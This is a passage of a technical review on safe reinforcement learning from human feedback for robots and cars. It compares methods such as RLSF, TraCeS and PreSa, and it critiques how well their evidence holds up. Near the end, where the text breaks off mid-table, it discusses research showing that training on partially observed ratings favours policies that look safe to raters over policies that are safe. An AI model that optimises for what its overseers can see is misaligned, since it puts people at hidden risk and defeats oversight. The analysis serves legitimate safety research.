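Suppose a rater watches the corridor robot for ten seconds and marks the rollout unsafe. If the robot chooses an action ten times a second, the label covers 100 states. Perhaps the rater chose that label because of only five of them, when the robot brushed past someone's elbow. Training needs a separate cost for each state, because assigning the same cost to all 100 would discourage driving down an empty corridor as much as brushing past people. Researchers call the problem of working out which states led to the label *credit assignment*.

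In Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the rater sees the whole rollout and labels each segment safe or unsafe. Shorter segments locate unsafe behavior more precisely but take more work to label. The rater must label a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. The researchers chose this rule because they expected overall impressions of a segment to be less consistent.

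If p(s, a) is the estimated probability that action a in state s is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product

$$P(\text{segment safe}) = \prod_t p(s_t, a_t)$$

The obvious approach is to adjust p until these products match the labels, but this breaks down for long segments. If each of 1,000 states has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is about 0.00004, and such tiny numbers make training unstable. RLSF therefore gives every state the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on single states. Many of these labels are wrong, since the empty corridor counts as unsafe whenever it shares a segment with a close pass. But the empty corridor also appears in safe segments. With enough data, the estimate approaches

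$$p^*(s, a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where the two counts are how often the state and action occur in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if p* is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rater labels 60 rollouts safe and 40 unsafe. The empty corridor appears once in every rollout, so its p* is 0.6 and its cost is 0. Passing a person at 30 centimetres appears in 20 rollouts, all unsafe, so its cost is 1. Braking for a person appears in 10 safe and 30 unsafe rollouts, so its p* is 0.25. Braking is harmless, but its cost is also 1 because it tends to happen shortly before a close pass.

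If the rater applies the rule perfectly, the learned cost can only err by being too high, because an unsafe state never appears in a segment labeled safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that if the feedback also covers every state, a policy that stays within the limit under the learned cost also stays within it under the true cost. However, overestimating the cost makes the policy more conservative than necessary. Raising the limit to compensate improved results in one task, but the proof no longer holds if the increase is larger than the overestimate, and the designer does not know how large the overestimate is.

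Real raters do not notice everything. By the same formula, a dangerous state gets a cost of zero if it appears more often in segments labelled safe than in those labelled unsafe. A scanner fault that nobody can see would therefore get a cost of zero, while a harmless but alarming noise could get the full cost. RLSF learns the cost of looking unsafe, which matches the cost of being unsafe only where raters can see the danger.

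### Asking only about unfamiliar rollouts

RLSF also shows the rater a rollout only if enough of its states are new. It turns each state into a short binary code that similar states usually share, and counts a state as new if the rater hasn't yet seen its code. Nearly every state is new at first, so the rater gets many queries early on and fewer as the policy settles. In one comparison, this method worked better with about 1,950 queries than either choosing rollouts at random or choosing those the classifier was least sure about, each with 2,000 queries.

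This saves effort for lasting hazards such as the door that opens outwards, but staff who get used to the robot could never revise their early labels. A designer who wants to track perceived safety would have to repeat some old questions.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ (lambda), is a penalty that the training program adjusts by itself, so the designer does not have to choose its size. It turns the constrained problem into

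$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where J_r is the expected reward, J_c the expected cost and d the limit. Two steps alternate. The learning algorithm improves the policy for the combined reward r − λc, and then the program updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The step size η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the corridor robot meets ten people a day. Squeezing past someone saves three seconds, worth 3 points, and has a learned cost of 1. The limit is two close passes a day, η is 0.2 and λ starts at zero. Training might go like this:

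| Round | Close passes per day | Excess over the limit | New λ | Net gain from a close pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | 3.4 | −0.4 |

The multiplier λ rises while the robot exceeds the limit. Once λ goes above 3, the penalty for close passes outweighs the reward they bring, and the robot gradually stops making them. Then λ falls until close passes become worthwhile again. If training goes well, λ settles near 3 and the robot makes about two close passes a day. Doubling the reward for speed would make λ settle near 6, and the designer wouldn't have to work out a new penalty.

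The robot exceeded its limit in the first three rounds, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator. The designer also has to know what the labels measure before setting the limit d. One event per thousand deliveries may be a reasonable limit if the labels mark collisions, but it would rule out almost any useful route if they mark moments that make somebody uneasy.

### How RLSF performed

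RLSF combines the Lagrange multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, in a method known as PPO-Lagrangian. In each round, RLSF collects rollouts, obtains labels for the unfamiliar ones, retrains the cost classifier and updates the policy.

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated tasks and three motorway scenarios, comparing it with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian using the true cost. In seven of the 11 tasks, RLSF earned roughly 80% or more of that run's reward. In Point Goal, where a simple robot must reach targets without running into obstacles, RLSF earned 24.7 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 26.2. RLSF's cost was 35, within the limit of 40. Of two rival methods that learn from good and bad rollouts, one earned 10.9 and exceeded the limit with a cost of 53, while the other earned 1.6. RLSF did less well in Point Push, where it earned 2.7 against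 PPO-Lagrangian's 6.0. In the motorway scenarios, it was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian.

These results provide less evidence than they seem to about how well RLSF identifies which states made an episode unsafe. One label covered a whole episode only in the tasks that limited the robot's position or speed. In the harder obstacle tasks and on the motorway, RLSF received a separate label for every state, so it didn't have to identify the unsafe ones itself. Labelling every state was unavoidable on the motorway because the untrained policy drove so badly that every longer segment would have been unsafe.

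A script produced all the labels by looking up the true cost, so the test assumes that perceived and actual safety agree and cannot show what happens when they differ. This limitation also applies to an encouraging result in which a four-legged robot was trained using the cost learned with the simple robot. It earned 1.20 in the Goal task, compared with 1.45 under the true cost, and stayed within the limit. Both robots need to avoid the same obstacles, but people may judge the same pass by an obstacle differently when a robot dog makes it.

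### Learning the limit as well

Low and Kumar (2025) drop the assumption that the designer knows the safety limit. Their method, TraCeS, learns both what counts as dangerous and how much danger is too much from labels that each cover a whole rollout or part of one.

They first tried estimating a cost for each step and a separate limit. The labels could not settle both, because adding the same constant to the limit and to the total cost leaves every prediction unchanged. TraCeS instead estimates the probability that the rollout is still safe after each step, and blames a step for the drop it causes:

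$$f_t = \frac{P(\text{safe up to step } t)}{P(\text{safe up to step } t-1)}, \qquad P(\text{whole rollout safe}) = \prod_t f_t$$

Suppose the probability is 0.95 after six seconds and 0.38 after seven. The factor for the seventh second, f_7, is then 0.38/0.95, or 0.4. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, so −ln f_t can serve as the cost of second t. For the seventh second, the cost is 0.92. To enforce their requirement that at least 90% of rollouts be safe, Low and Kumar limit the average total cost per rollout to −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The seventh second's cost alone is almost nine times that limit. PPO-Lagrangian can then train the policy with these costs as usual.

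The network also keeps a summary of what has happened so far, so it can assign the same action a low cost early in a rollout and a high cost later. RLSF cannot represent this, because its cost depends only on the current state and action. This difference could matter for perceived safety, since someone may tolerate one close pass but object to the third within a minute.

Low and Kumar compared the methods on 12 simulated tasks with a true cost limit of 25. A script again supplied the labels, marking a rollout unsafe when its total true cost exceeded the limit, so perceived and actual safety agreed by design. The table gives the average reward, then the average true cost, for four of the tasks. In the circle tasks, the robot must stay within boundaries, while Ant and Walker2d are walking robots with a speed limit.

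| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost known | RLSF, limit known | TraCeS | Labelled rollouts, RLSF / TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 3,244 / 5,830 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 7,479 / 4,005 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 9,036 / 4,657 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 15,227 / 5,735 |

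TraCeS kept the average cost below the limit of 25 in all 12 tasks. RLSF often stayed far below the limit, as expected of a method that overestimates danger. PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost, ended slightly above 25 in PointCircle2, CarCircle2 and Hopper. So the multiplier does not guarantee that the final policy meets its limit, even with a perfect cost function.

The learned blame usually peaked just after the true total passed 25, when the correct label changed from safe to unsafe. The peaks explain the label well, but the violation that pushed the total past 25 was no worse than the ones before it. An engineer who used the peaks to look for the most dangerous moments would often find just the violation that changed the label.

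TraCeS also needs many labels. Watching 4,000 ten-second rollouts would take a person 11 hours, and Low and Kumar had already trained the model on other labelled data until it was about 95% accurate.

### Training a policy without a cost function

Any error in a learned cost carries over into the policy trained on it, and strong optimisation makes the problem worse. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa, which learns a policy directly from a fixed set of recordings without first learning a cost. For each pair of recorded segments, the rater chooses the one that does the task better and, separately, marks each segment safe or unsafe.

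PreSa starts with a reference policy, π_ref, that imitates the recordings. It then scores each segment by how much more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to take the same actions:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}, \qquad P(\text{safe}\,|\,\sigma) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(\sigma) - z)}}$$

Here σ is the segment, β sets the scale, and z is the average score of all segments. Suppose the reference policy squeezes past people with probability 0.2 and the new policy does so with probability 0.05. With β = 1, that action scores ln(0.05/0.2), or −1.39. With z = 0, the formula gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is unsafe, which agrees with the rater's label if the rater marked it unsafe. The policy therefore also acts as a classifier of safety labels. Training fits the policy to the rater's task preferences while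 requiring the average probability assigned to the correct labels to be at least δ. A Lagrange multiplier rises while that average is below δ.

The threshold δ sets how clearly the policy must distinguish between the recorded segments that the rater called safe and unsafe, so setting it to 0.95 does not make 95% of rollouts safe. A higher δ did lead to safer behaviour in tests. In a simulated drone task, raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit. Gong and colleagues also prove that results on a large enough dataset carry over to new segments drawn from the same source as the recordings. They conclude that a policy that looks safe on the data will probably stay safe in use, but the proof does not cover situations that a new policy may reach and the old ones never did.

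The main test used 38 simulated tasks and 10,000 pairs per dataset, with labels computed from the true reward and cost. PreSa kept the average cost within the limit on 31 tasks. Safe RLHF, a method developed for language models, learns separate reward and cost functions. An adaptation of it stayed within the limit on 12 tasks, though it often earned more reward than PreSa. Imitating complete recordings known to be safe also stayed within the limit on 31 tasks, but this requires the true cost.

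As with RLSF and TraCeS, using these labels means assuming that perceived and actual safety agree. When Gong and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the safety labels in the drone task, the cost rose from 0.72 to 0.92 times the limit. With 20% flipped, it rose to 1.20 times the limit. As in Pek's lunar-lander test, these random errors don't reproduce mistakes that raters share. A script could imitate shared mistakes by labelling rollouts with a formula for perceived safety while the researchers count collisions separately, but none of the three studies did this.

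### Results with real people

Gong and colleagues also trained PreSa on human feedback, in a driving simulator with an intersection and a U-turn. People gave task preferences, safety labels and overall preferences in separate sessions, so that one answer would not influence the next. People then judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each rollout.

| Share of rollouts judged safe | Intersection | U-turn |
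|---|---|---|
| PreSa, separate feedback on task and safety | 87% | 83% |
| Overall preferences only | 80% | 73% |
| Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% |

This is weak evidence for asking about safety separately. The researchers evaluated ten rollouts for each of three training runs. If that means 30 rollouts per task, PreSa beat learning from overall preferences by two rollouts at the intersection and three at the U-turn. The outcome is also perceived safety, because people both labeled the training data and judged the final policies. Counting collisions in the simulator would have shown whether the policies that looked safer also crashed less.

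In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ask people for reasons as well as preferences. Their method, DROPJ, first learns a simulator, called a *world model*, from recordings of a car-racing game. A person then drives in the simulator for about five minutes, making some mistakes on purpose, so no real car has to crash to produce examples. Next, the person views pairs of short clips, labels each clip as safe or unsafe, and gives a preference only if both are safe.

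The answers become targets for a Bradley–Terry model. If only the first clip is safe, the target probability of preferring it is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, the target is 0.75. If both are unsafe, the target is 0.5, even if one is much worse. The model reaches a target of 0.75 when the first clip's total reward is about 1.1 higher than the second's. It can never quite reach a target of 1, so training keeps widening the reward gap between safe and unsafe clips. But a single reward still combines safety with progress, and the method sets no limit on harm.

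DROPJ then drives by planning, without reinforcement learning. It tests many action sequences in the world model, executes the start of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again. For comparison, a reinforcement-learning agent trained in the actual game with the true reward spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning.

With 500 comparisons, which took one person about 66 minutes, the car left the road significantly less often than when the same method used preferences without reasons. It slowed down for bends and scored lower on track coverage than the better preference-only version. Asking about safety added less than a second per comparison.

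In a harder version with potholes and other cars, people named the most serious problem in a clip. Giving one reason a slightly higher target than another shifted the car's priorities, sometimes with side effects. Lowering the target for collisions from 1 to 0.98 also made the car hit slightly more potholes, because other cars pushed it into them. For the corridor robot, stated reasons could separate the office worker's discomfort from her warning about the door.

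A second person labelled the original racing clips, so agreement between two raters can be measured. Of 600 pairs, both raters skipped 172 and only one skipped another 38, because the clip was ambiguous or the learned simulator had garbled it. Where both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. The 2% understates disagreement because many of the hardest cases were skipped. The instructions also defined leaving the road as unsafe, so the raters were mostly reporting a visible fact and had little room to express unease.

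Even so, their differences affected the driving. The second person treated most borderline cases at the edge of the road as safe, and the car trained on those answers drove near the edge slightly more often. It never touched the grass in testing, and its score was about the same. On a real road, driving near the edge would leave less room for a gust of wind or a late correction.

### Correcting the robot while it moves

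A person can also tell a robot directly which way to go. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses such corrections to learn a constraint for a controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The constraint is a weighted sum of features, such as functions of the robot's position, and the weights are unknown. The user presses a key for "left" or "right" and doesn't have to say how far.

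The program starts with a box containing every allowed combination of weights. It assumes that, on average, a correction points towards a better balance of safety and progress, with safety counting for more near the boundary. Each correction therefore rules out part of the box, and the program uses a point near the centre of what remains until the next correction. With r weights, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, or at least half for two weights. If no combination in the original box fits, the estimates move to its edge and the program reports failure. A designer can take this as a warning that the chosen range of constraints cannot express what the user wants.

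In simulations of a swinging pendulum, a script with access to the true constraint gave the corrections, so these tests again assume that perceived and actual safety agree. The method needed about 12 corrections on average, compared with 240 for a method that also used the size of the corrections. Xie and colleagues then had people steer a simulated drone through a gate and a simulated robot arm through a slot, and taught a real arm to pour water while moving. They report that tens of corrections were enough. In both simulated tasks, the robot had to get past obstacles it had no information about, so the users were teaching it about a physical hazard.

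The researchers note that "safety perception can vary among users". In their example, some diners are happy to have a restaurant robot within a foot or two, while others want it further away.

The method also assumes that people correct the robot while it is still in a position they consider safe, so it treats each correction as evidence that the current plan is acceptable. Someone who reacts a second late to the corridor robot, which travels at 0.75 metres per second, lets it come 75 centimetres closer than she intended. The method would then count the shorter distance as acceptable to her.

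## Keeping a fixed limit on harm while adapting to the user

A restaurant robot can keep a different distance from each diner, but designers can only measure its collision rate over many dinners, and it may hit someone other than the diner who rated it. A designer who wants one policy to be both safe and perceived as safe has to decide how many extra collisions, if any, a better rating can justify.

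### Weighted scores and limits

Suppose the designer has trained three policies for the corridor robot and knows each one's collision probability per delivery and average perceived-safety rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer could subtract 20 times the collision probability from the rating and choose the policy with the highest result.

| Policy | Collision probability | Rating | Score | Within a limit of 0.2%? |
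|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.48 | Yes |
| B | 1% | 0.9 | 0.70 | No |
| C | 0.2% | 0.7 | 0.66 | Yes |

Choosing by score selects B, the most dangerous policy. Over 10,000 deliveries, B would cause about 100 collisions, compared with 20 for C and 10 for A. Another rule is to exclude every policy with a collision rate above 0.2% and then choose the one with the highest rating among the rest, which is C.

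At a weight of 20, a 0.2-point gain in rating offsets one extra collision per hundred deliveries. A higher weight would correct this particular choice, since C beats B at any weight above 25. But at a weight of 30, C leads only by 0.64 to 0.60. If B learned to nod at people and its rating rose to 0.95, it would score 0.65 and win again, while hitting just as many people. Raising the weight increases the rating gain needed to offset a collision, but good ratings can still offset it.

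The right weight also depends on which policies are available. If C's rating were 0.54, the limit would still select C, but no weight would, because B beats C at weights below 45 and A beats C at weights above 40.

A weakness of limits is that policies get no credit for staying well below them. The rule ranks C above A even though C causes twice as many collisions. A designer who considers this a bad trade-off can lower the limit to 0.1%, or keep a collision penalty to choose among the policies that meet the limit.

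Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, tested how well one weight carries over between tasks. They trained a reward on simulated users' preferences, which reflected both personal goals and a shared wish to avoid danger. They then added this reward, with equal weight, to the reward for a new task. In one running task, the resulting policy earned as much as a benchmark policy that knew the true safety cost, and it was never unsafe. In another, it earned only 44% as much as the benchmark on their scale and still incurred 11% of the safety cost of a policy trained on the task reward alone.

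However, adding rewards worked well when the simulated preferences concerned only safety, matching the benchmark on both reward and cost when averaged over six tasks. So part of the problem came from mixing people's goals with their views on safety. A designer who asks about safety separately may find a weighted sum easier to tune, though the sum would still set no maximum on harm.

### A cost limit that depends on the user

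In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) let the user influence the limit itself. Their simulated car starts on a ramp and must join a motorway within a 70-metre merge zone. Twice a second, the policy chooses to move left, move right, accelerate, brake or carry on. The safety cost covers collisions, risky situations such as trying to enter an occupied lane, and pointless decisions such as turning right after merging.

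The limit on this cost lies between 0 and 0.1. It depends on how much risk the user accepts, on a scale from 0 to 100%, and on how dense the traffic is:

| User's attitude to risk | High density | Medium density | Low density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Small limit | Small limit | Medium limit |
| Neutral | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
| Aggressive | Medium limit | Large limit | Large limit |

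These rules are *fuzzy*, so a value can belong partly to two categories. A user at 45% is partly conservative and partly neutral, and a density of 0.57 is partly low and partly medium, so four of the nine rules apply at once. Each applies as strongly as the weaker of its two conditions. Here, "small" gets a strength of 0.25, "medium" 0.35 and "large" 0.65. The program cuts off each category's curve at its strength, merges the areas under the curves and takes the centre of the merged area, which gives a limit of 0.0595. Li and colleagues write elsewhere that an aggressive user in light traffic gets a small limit, but this calculation follows the table.

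Training then uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the expected cost within the limit. A separate shield simulates each action before the car takes it. If the shield predicts that moving left would cause a collision, the car brakes instead. It also brakes if accelerating or carrying on would keep it level with a car in the target lane, and it ignores a pointless turn to the right. The user's attitude to risk has no effect on these checks.

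Li and colleagues trained the policies in medium traffic and tested each one 400 times at each density. The table gives the collision rate, the average cost and the average time to merge. The full method also looks several steps ahead when it estimates future reward and cost.

| Method | High density | Medium density | Low density |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, no shield | 1.0% / 0.44 / 11.6 s | 0.8% / 0.25 / 11.3 s | 0.5% / 0.10 / 10.8 s |
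| Limit only | 0.3% / 0.23 / 12.1 s | 0.5% / 0.13 / 11.5 s | 0.5% / 0.04 / 11.0 s |
| Limit and shield | 1.0% / 0.02 / 12.3 s | 0.8% / 0.02 / 11.6 s | 0.3% / 0.02 / 11.0 s |
| Full method | 0.3% / 0.02 / 11.9 s | 0.5% / 0.02 / 11.5 s | 0.5% / 0.02 / 11.0 s |

The full method kept the average cost at 0.02 at every density and took at most 0.3 seconds longer than the policy with no limit or shield. Its effect on collisions is much less certain. A rate of 0.3% is about one collision in 400 runs and 1.0% is about four, so chance could explain all the differences. In dense traffic, there were more collisions with both the limit and the shield than with the limit alone.

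The drop in cost is also partly due to how the cost is calculated. It penalizes several of the manoeuvres that the shield replaces, but the program calculates it after the replacement. The density labels are also somewhat unclear, because the printed formula for the gaps between cars leaves *more* room at high density. Merging took longest at high density, so the labels are probably right and the formula misprinted.

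No real users judged the outcome. Li and colleagues wrote the rules from what they call "human knowledge" and represented the user in their experiments as a number. The only human participant steered the simulated car with the arrow keys to provide speed and steering curves for comparison. It is therefore unknown whether a passenger who chose "conservative" would feel safer. A taste for risk also differs from perceived safety, because someone who merges aggressively when driving may be frightened when a machine does the same.

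The researchers also trained policies with limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. The average cost rose sharply with the larger limits while the reward hardly changed, and 0.01 gave the best results on both. This undermines the case for letting users choose the limit, because a looser one would give an aggressive user a more dangerous car for almost no extra reward. Yet the fuzzy rules gave a user slightly more cautious than neutral a limit nearly six times as high as 0.01. The reward may leave out something that impatient passengers value, but a study would have to show this before a designer loosened the limit for them.

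### Risk to people who did not choose it

A passenger who asks for a more aggressive merge also affects the drivers already on the motorway. The cost in the merging method includes collisions with their cars, so a higher limit lets the policy put them at more risk. In dense traffic, switching from "neutral" to "aggressive" raises the limit from small to medium without the other drivers' consent.

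The shield reduces this problem because its checks are the same for every user. But it predicts that other cars will hold their speed, so it can miss a collision with a driver who accelerates to close a gap. Li and colleagues did not report collision rates for different users, so the size of the added risk is unknown. We can't work it out from the limit either, because the limit applies to a total that includes both collisions and harmless mistakes, so a limit of 0.06 could permit many pointless turns or a few crashes.

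The corridor robot raises the same issue when the person waiting for a parcel selects "fast" and somebody else meets the robot on its way. One remedy is to separate the costs by who bears them:

$$\max_\pi \; U_{\text{user}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{others}}(\pi) \le d_{\text{others}}, \quad J_{\text{user}}(\pi) \le d_{\text{user}}$$

Here U is how well the policy suits the user, and the two J's are the expected harm to other people and to the user. The user could adjust U and perhaps the limit d_user, while somebody accountable to the public, such as a regulator, sets the limit d_others. The two limits can't be fully separated on a road, because most crashes endanger both the user and other people. If a user accepts one crash in 100 merges but the limit for others is one in 1,000, the stricter limit applies to any crash that involves another car. The user's tolerance then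 matters only for risks such as a sudden stop that throws the passenger forward.

An average over all other people can hide harm to a few of them. Suppose one person in 50 uses crutches, and the robot hits 5% of the crutch users it meets but nobody else. Its overall collision probability is 0.1%, below the 0.2% limit that excluded policy B. A separate limit for people on crutches would rule this robot out, but only if somebody tests it with them.

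Cautious settings can harm other people too. A merging car that keeps rejecting gaps in traffic may reach the end of the ramp and have to join fast traffic from a near standstill. Designers therefore have to measure the risk to others at every setting they offer.

### Starting from a baseline objective

Another approach is to define the task first and ask people only about what it leaves undecided. *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that first trains a policy on a baseline reward written by a designer, which might, for example, reward a robot for reaching a waypoint. People then compare pairs of rollouts, and the method learns a second reward from their choices. Because the baseline has already narrowed the range of policies, people need to give preferences only where their input matters most.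 The researchers collected preferences in a user study and used them to train a policy for a robot moving among people.

The method looks for *Pareto-optimal* policies, which cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Feedback can change the second reward, and with it the trade-offs the robot makes. Feedback cannot change the baseline, but it can lead to a policy that scores lower on it.

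A Pareto-optimal policy can therefore still exceed a safety limit. Policies A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal because each higher-rated policy has more collisions. Even if the baseline included a penalty for collisions, strong preferences for B's style could outweigh it. A designer can add a limit by discarding every policy above 0.2% before people compare the rest. *MORAL* (2022) combines demonstrations of social norms from several experts and uses preferences to tune the weights among its objectives, so it would also need an added limit.

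*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) lets users adjust efficiency, speed, and distance from people and objects, but not the core requirements of avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. This division is sensible, but avoiding collisions is still one component of a reward, which sets no maximum on how often collisions happen.

Dance and Choi (2020), in *Fast adaptation of reinforcement learned robot navigation skills to human preferences*, used hard limits and trained a single policy that takes seven settings as input. Four are the robot's maximum speeds and accelerations, for driving and for turning. The other three are the shortest acceptable time to a collision, the penalty for going below it, and the penalty for an emergency stop. An expert sets an allowed range for each setting, and a program searches within these ranges for the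 combination that people like best. The robot cannot exceed its chosen maximum speed, even to earn more reward, and changing a setting doesn't require retraining.

Five people each answered 20 comparisons about a robot that delivers drinks in a café. They then preferred the robot with the chosen settings in 28 of 30 pairs of videos. The other robot in each pair used random settings from the allowed ranges, which is a weak baseline. Participants also judged which robot suited the café better, not which seemed safer.

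User feedback can change the settings only within the ranges the expert has set. The expert still has to check combinations, because settings that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second stops within 0.75 metres if it brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, but needs 2.25 metres if it brakes at 0.5. If the ranges allow that speed with either braking rate, people who like a fast robot that brakes gently will choose the combination with the longer stopping distance.

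*PTDRLHF* (2025) used human feedback to keep adjusting the parameters of an existing navigation system while the robot moved. In simulation, the robot stayed 20% further from people and obstacles than with an earlier version trained without feedback, and was only slightly slower. It also did better on nearly all subjective measures in real-world trials. Adapting to people seems to have increased physical clearance here, but this isn't guaranteed, since other users might prefer a robot that passes closer.

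### Safe skills from many people's preferences

Lin and Brown build the restriction into the actions that a policy can choose. Their starting point is that people may want different things but agree about danger. Simulated users, for example, prefer different destinations, but all want the robot to keep out of the same area. For user z, the assumed reward is

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

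where the shared part is −K for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. If K is more than twice the largest personal reward or penalty that a user can collect over a whole rollout, every user ranks every safe rollout above every unsafe one. For 100 steps worth up to 1 point each way, K has to exceed 200. An unsafe rollout that is otherwise perfect then scores below −100, while even the worst safe rollout scores −100.

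The method has two stages. In the first, a neural network summarises each user's preferences in a short code, based on that user's comparisons. The method then trains a policy that behaves differently for each code, and each behaviour is called a *skill*. In the second stage, the skills stay frozen. For a new task, a higher-level policy picks a code at every step to maximise only the task reward. It cannot choose an action directly, and a penalty discourages it from picking codes unlike those from the first stage, because the skills they produce might be unsafe.

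In the first stage, feedback can change everything, including what counts as safe. After that, the task reward and a new user's wishes can change only the order in which the robot uses its skills, not the skills themselves.

Averaged over the six simulated tasks, two versions of the method earned 93% and 92% of the benchmark's reward on the normalised scale, with 3% and 2% of the safety cost of a policy trained on the task alone. The equally weighted sum earned 82%, with a safety cost of 5%. In a task about reaching targets, however, one version had a safety cost of 17%, compared with 10% for the weighted sum.

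The skill method performed better than the weighted sum when one group of users supplied ten times as much data as the others. With a weighted sum, the robot tended to pursue the majority's goal even when the new task required a different one. The skill method's average results changed by less than 0.02, while the weighted sum's worsened by at least 0.1.

The result depends on perceived and actual safety agreeing, which they did because all the preferences came from a formula that included the true safety cost. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, the policies became less safe but their task reward hardly changed, so a designer who monitored only deliveries and speed would not notice the drop in safety.

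Freezing the skills also preserves any mistake that the raters share. The assumption that raters agree is more plausible for collisions than for comfort. Most people would prefer any delivery without a collision to any delivery with one, but they disagree about what distance is comfortable.

Switching between skills can also be hazardous. Passing on the left and passing on the right may each be safe, but a robot that alternates between them could drive straight at somebody. Lin and Brown prove that combining skills is safe if each skill is optimal, because an optimal skill never makes a move that leaves only dangerous options. Real skills are imperfect, and Lin and Brown's bound on unsafe actions grows with the imperfection. A robot halfway between two ways of passing may also be in a position that was rare in the training of both skills, so a shield based on physical measurements would still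 be useful underneath them.

### When the limit is wrong or the robot freezes

A fixed limit may be set at the wrong value. Nobody can derive 0.2% from first principles, and a simulator or a short test gives only a rough idea of whether a policy meets the limit.

These are good reasons to check the limit, but a weighted score also needs a number, and its meaning is harder to see. A weight of 20 implies accepting one collision per 20 deliveries in exchange for raising the rating from 0 to 1, which few building managers would agree to. They can discuss a limit of two collisions per thousand deliveries and compare it with accident records. A fixed limit should still change when new evidence about injuries arrives or when those responsible decide that fewer collisions are acceptable, but not when users say that they feel comfortable.

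The other objection is that a robot with a strict limit may stop moving in a crowd, because every path carries some risk of contact. Researchers call this the *freezing robot problem*. Adapting to the user cannot solve it if no path meets the limit.

The merging results suggest that a limit and a shield need not cause freezing. In dense traffic, the full method succeeded in 99% of runs, compared with 94.5% without a limit or shield. But a run counted as a success only if its total cost stayed below 0.5, so the measure favours methods that reduce cost. The merging times are better evidence, though real drivers may be less willing than simulated ones to leave a gap.

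*A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses the problem with a shield that can adjust its controller's parameters. In simulated navigation tasks, robots with this shield reached more goals than robots with conventional shields, and had fewer collisions than robots trained with cost constraints. Rigid shields therefore seem to cause some freezing, which designers can reduce without accepting more harm.

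In other cases, no available action satisfies the limit, so the designer has to choose a fallback beforehand. The corridor robot can usually stop and wait, unless it is blocking a fire exit. For a car at the end of a ramp, stopping may be more dangerous than merging into a tight gap, so the fallback should be the action with the least expected harm to everyone, whatever risk setting the passenger has chosen.

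## Policies that look safer or more dangerous than they are

Suppose raters watch the corridor robot through one camera, which covers the straight part of the corridor but not the blind corner at the end. Two policies look identical on camera, but one takes the corner at 0.3 metres per second and the other at 0.75. If someone steps out 20 centimetres ahead, the robot stops within 5 centimetres under the slower policy but hits them at 0.4 metres per second under the faster one.

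Both policies get the same ratings, so a reward or cost learned from those ratings cannot distinguish them. Training selects the fast policy because it saves three seconds on the 1.5 metres around the corner, which is worth 3 points in the robot's original reward. Even a saving worth a hundredth of a point would be enough. More raters would not help, because they would all watch the same footage. The designer needs a second camera, a count of collisions or a speed rule for corners. A fixed limit on harm protects people here only if somebody measures the harm at the corner.

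### Rewarding what raters can see

The ratings in this example are uninformative, but ratings can also push a policy towards worse behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a rater who sees only part of each rollout. She forms a belief about what probably happened and compares rollouts by their expected value under that belief, but standard training methods assume that she saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same recording, these methods favour the policy with the highest *estimated* value, J_obs, over the one with the highest true value, J. This holds even with unlimited comparisons.

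For the corridor, suppose a run is worth 8 points if the robot takes the corner slowly and 5 if it takes it fast, counting time and the risk of injury. A longer route that stays in view of the camera is worth 6. A trusting rater assumes the robot takes the corner slowly 80% of the time, so she values every run around it at 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4. A sceptical rater assumes 20%, which gives 5.6.

| Behaviour | True value | Trusting rater's estimate | Sceptical rater's estimate |
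|---|---|---|---|
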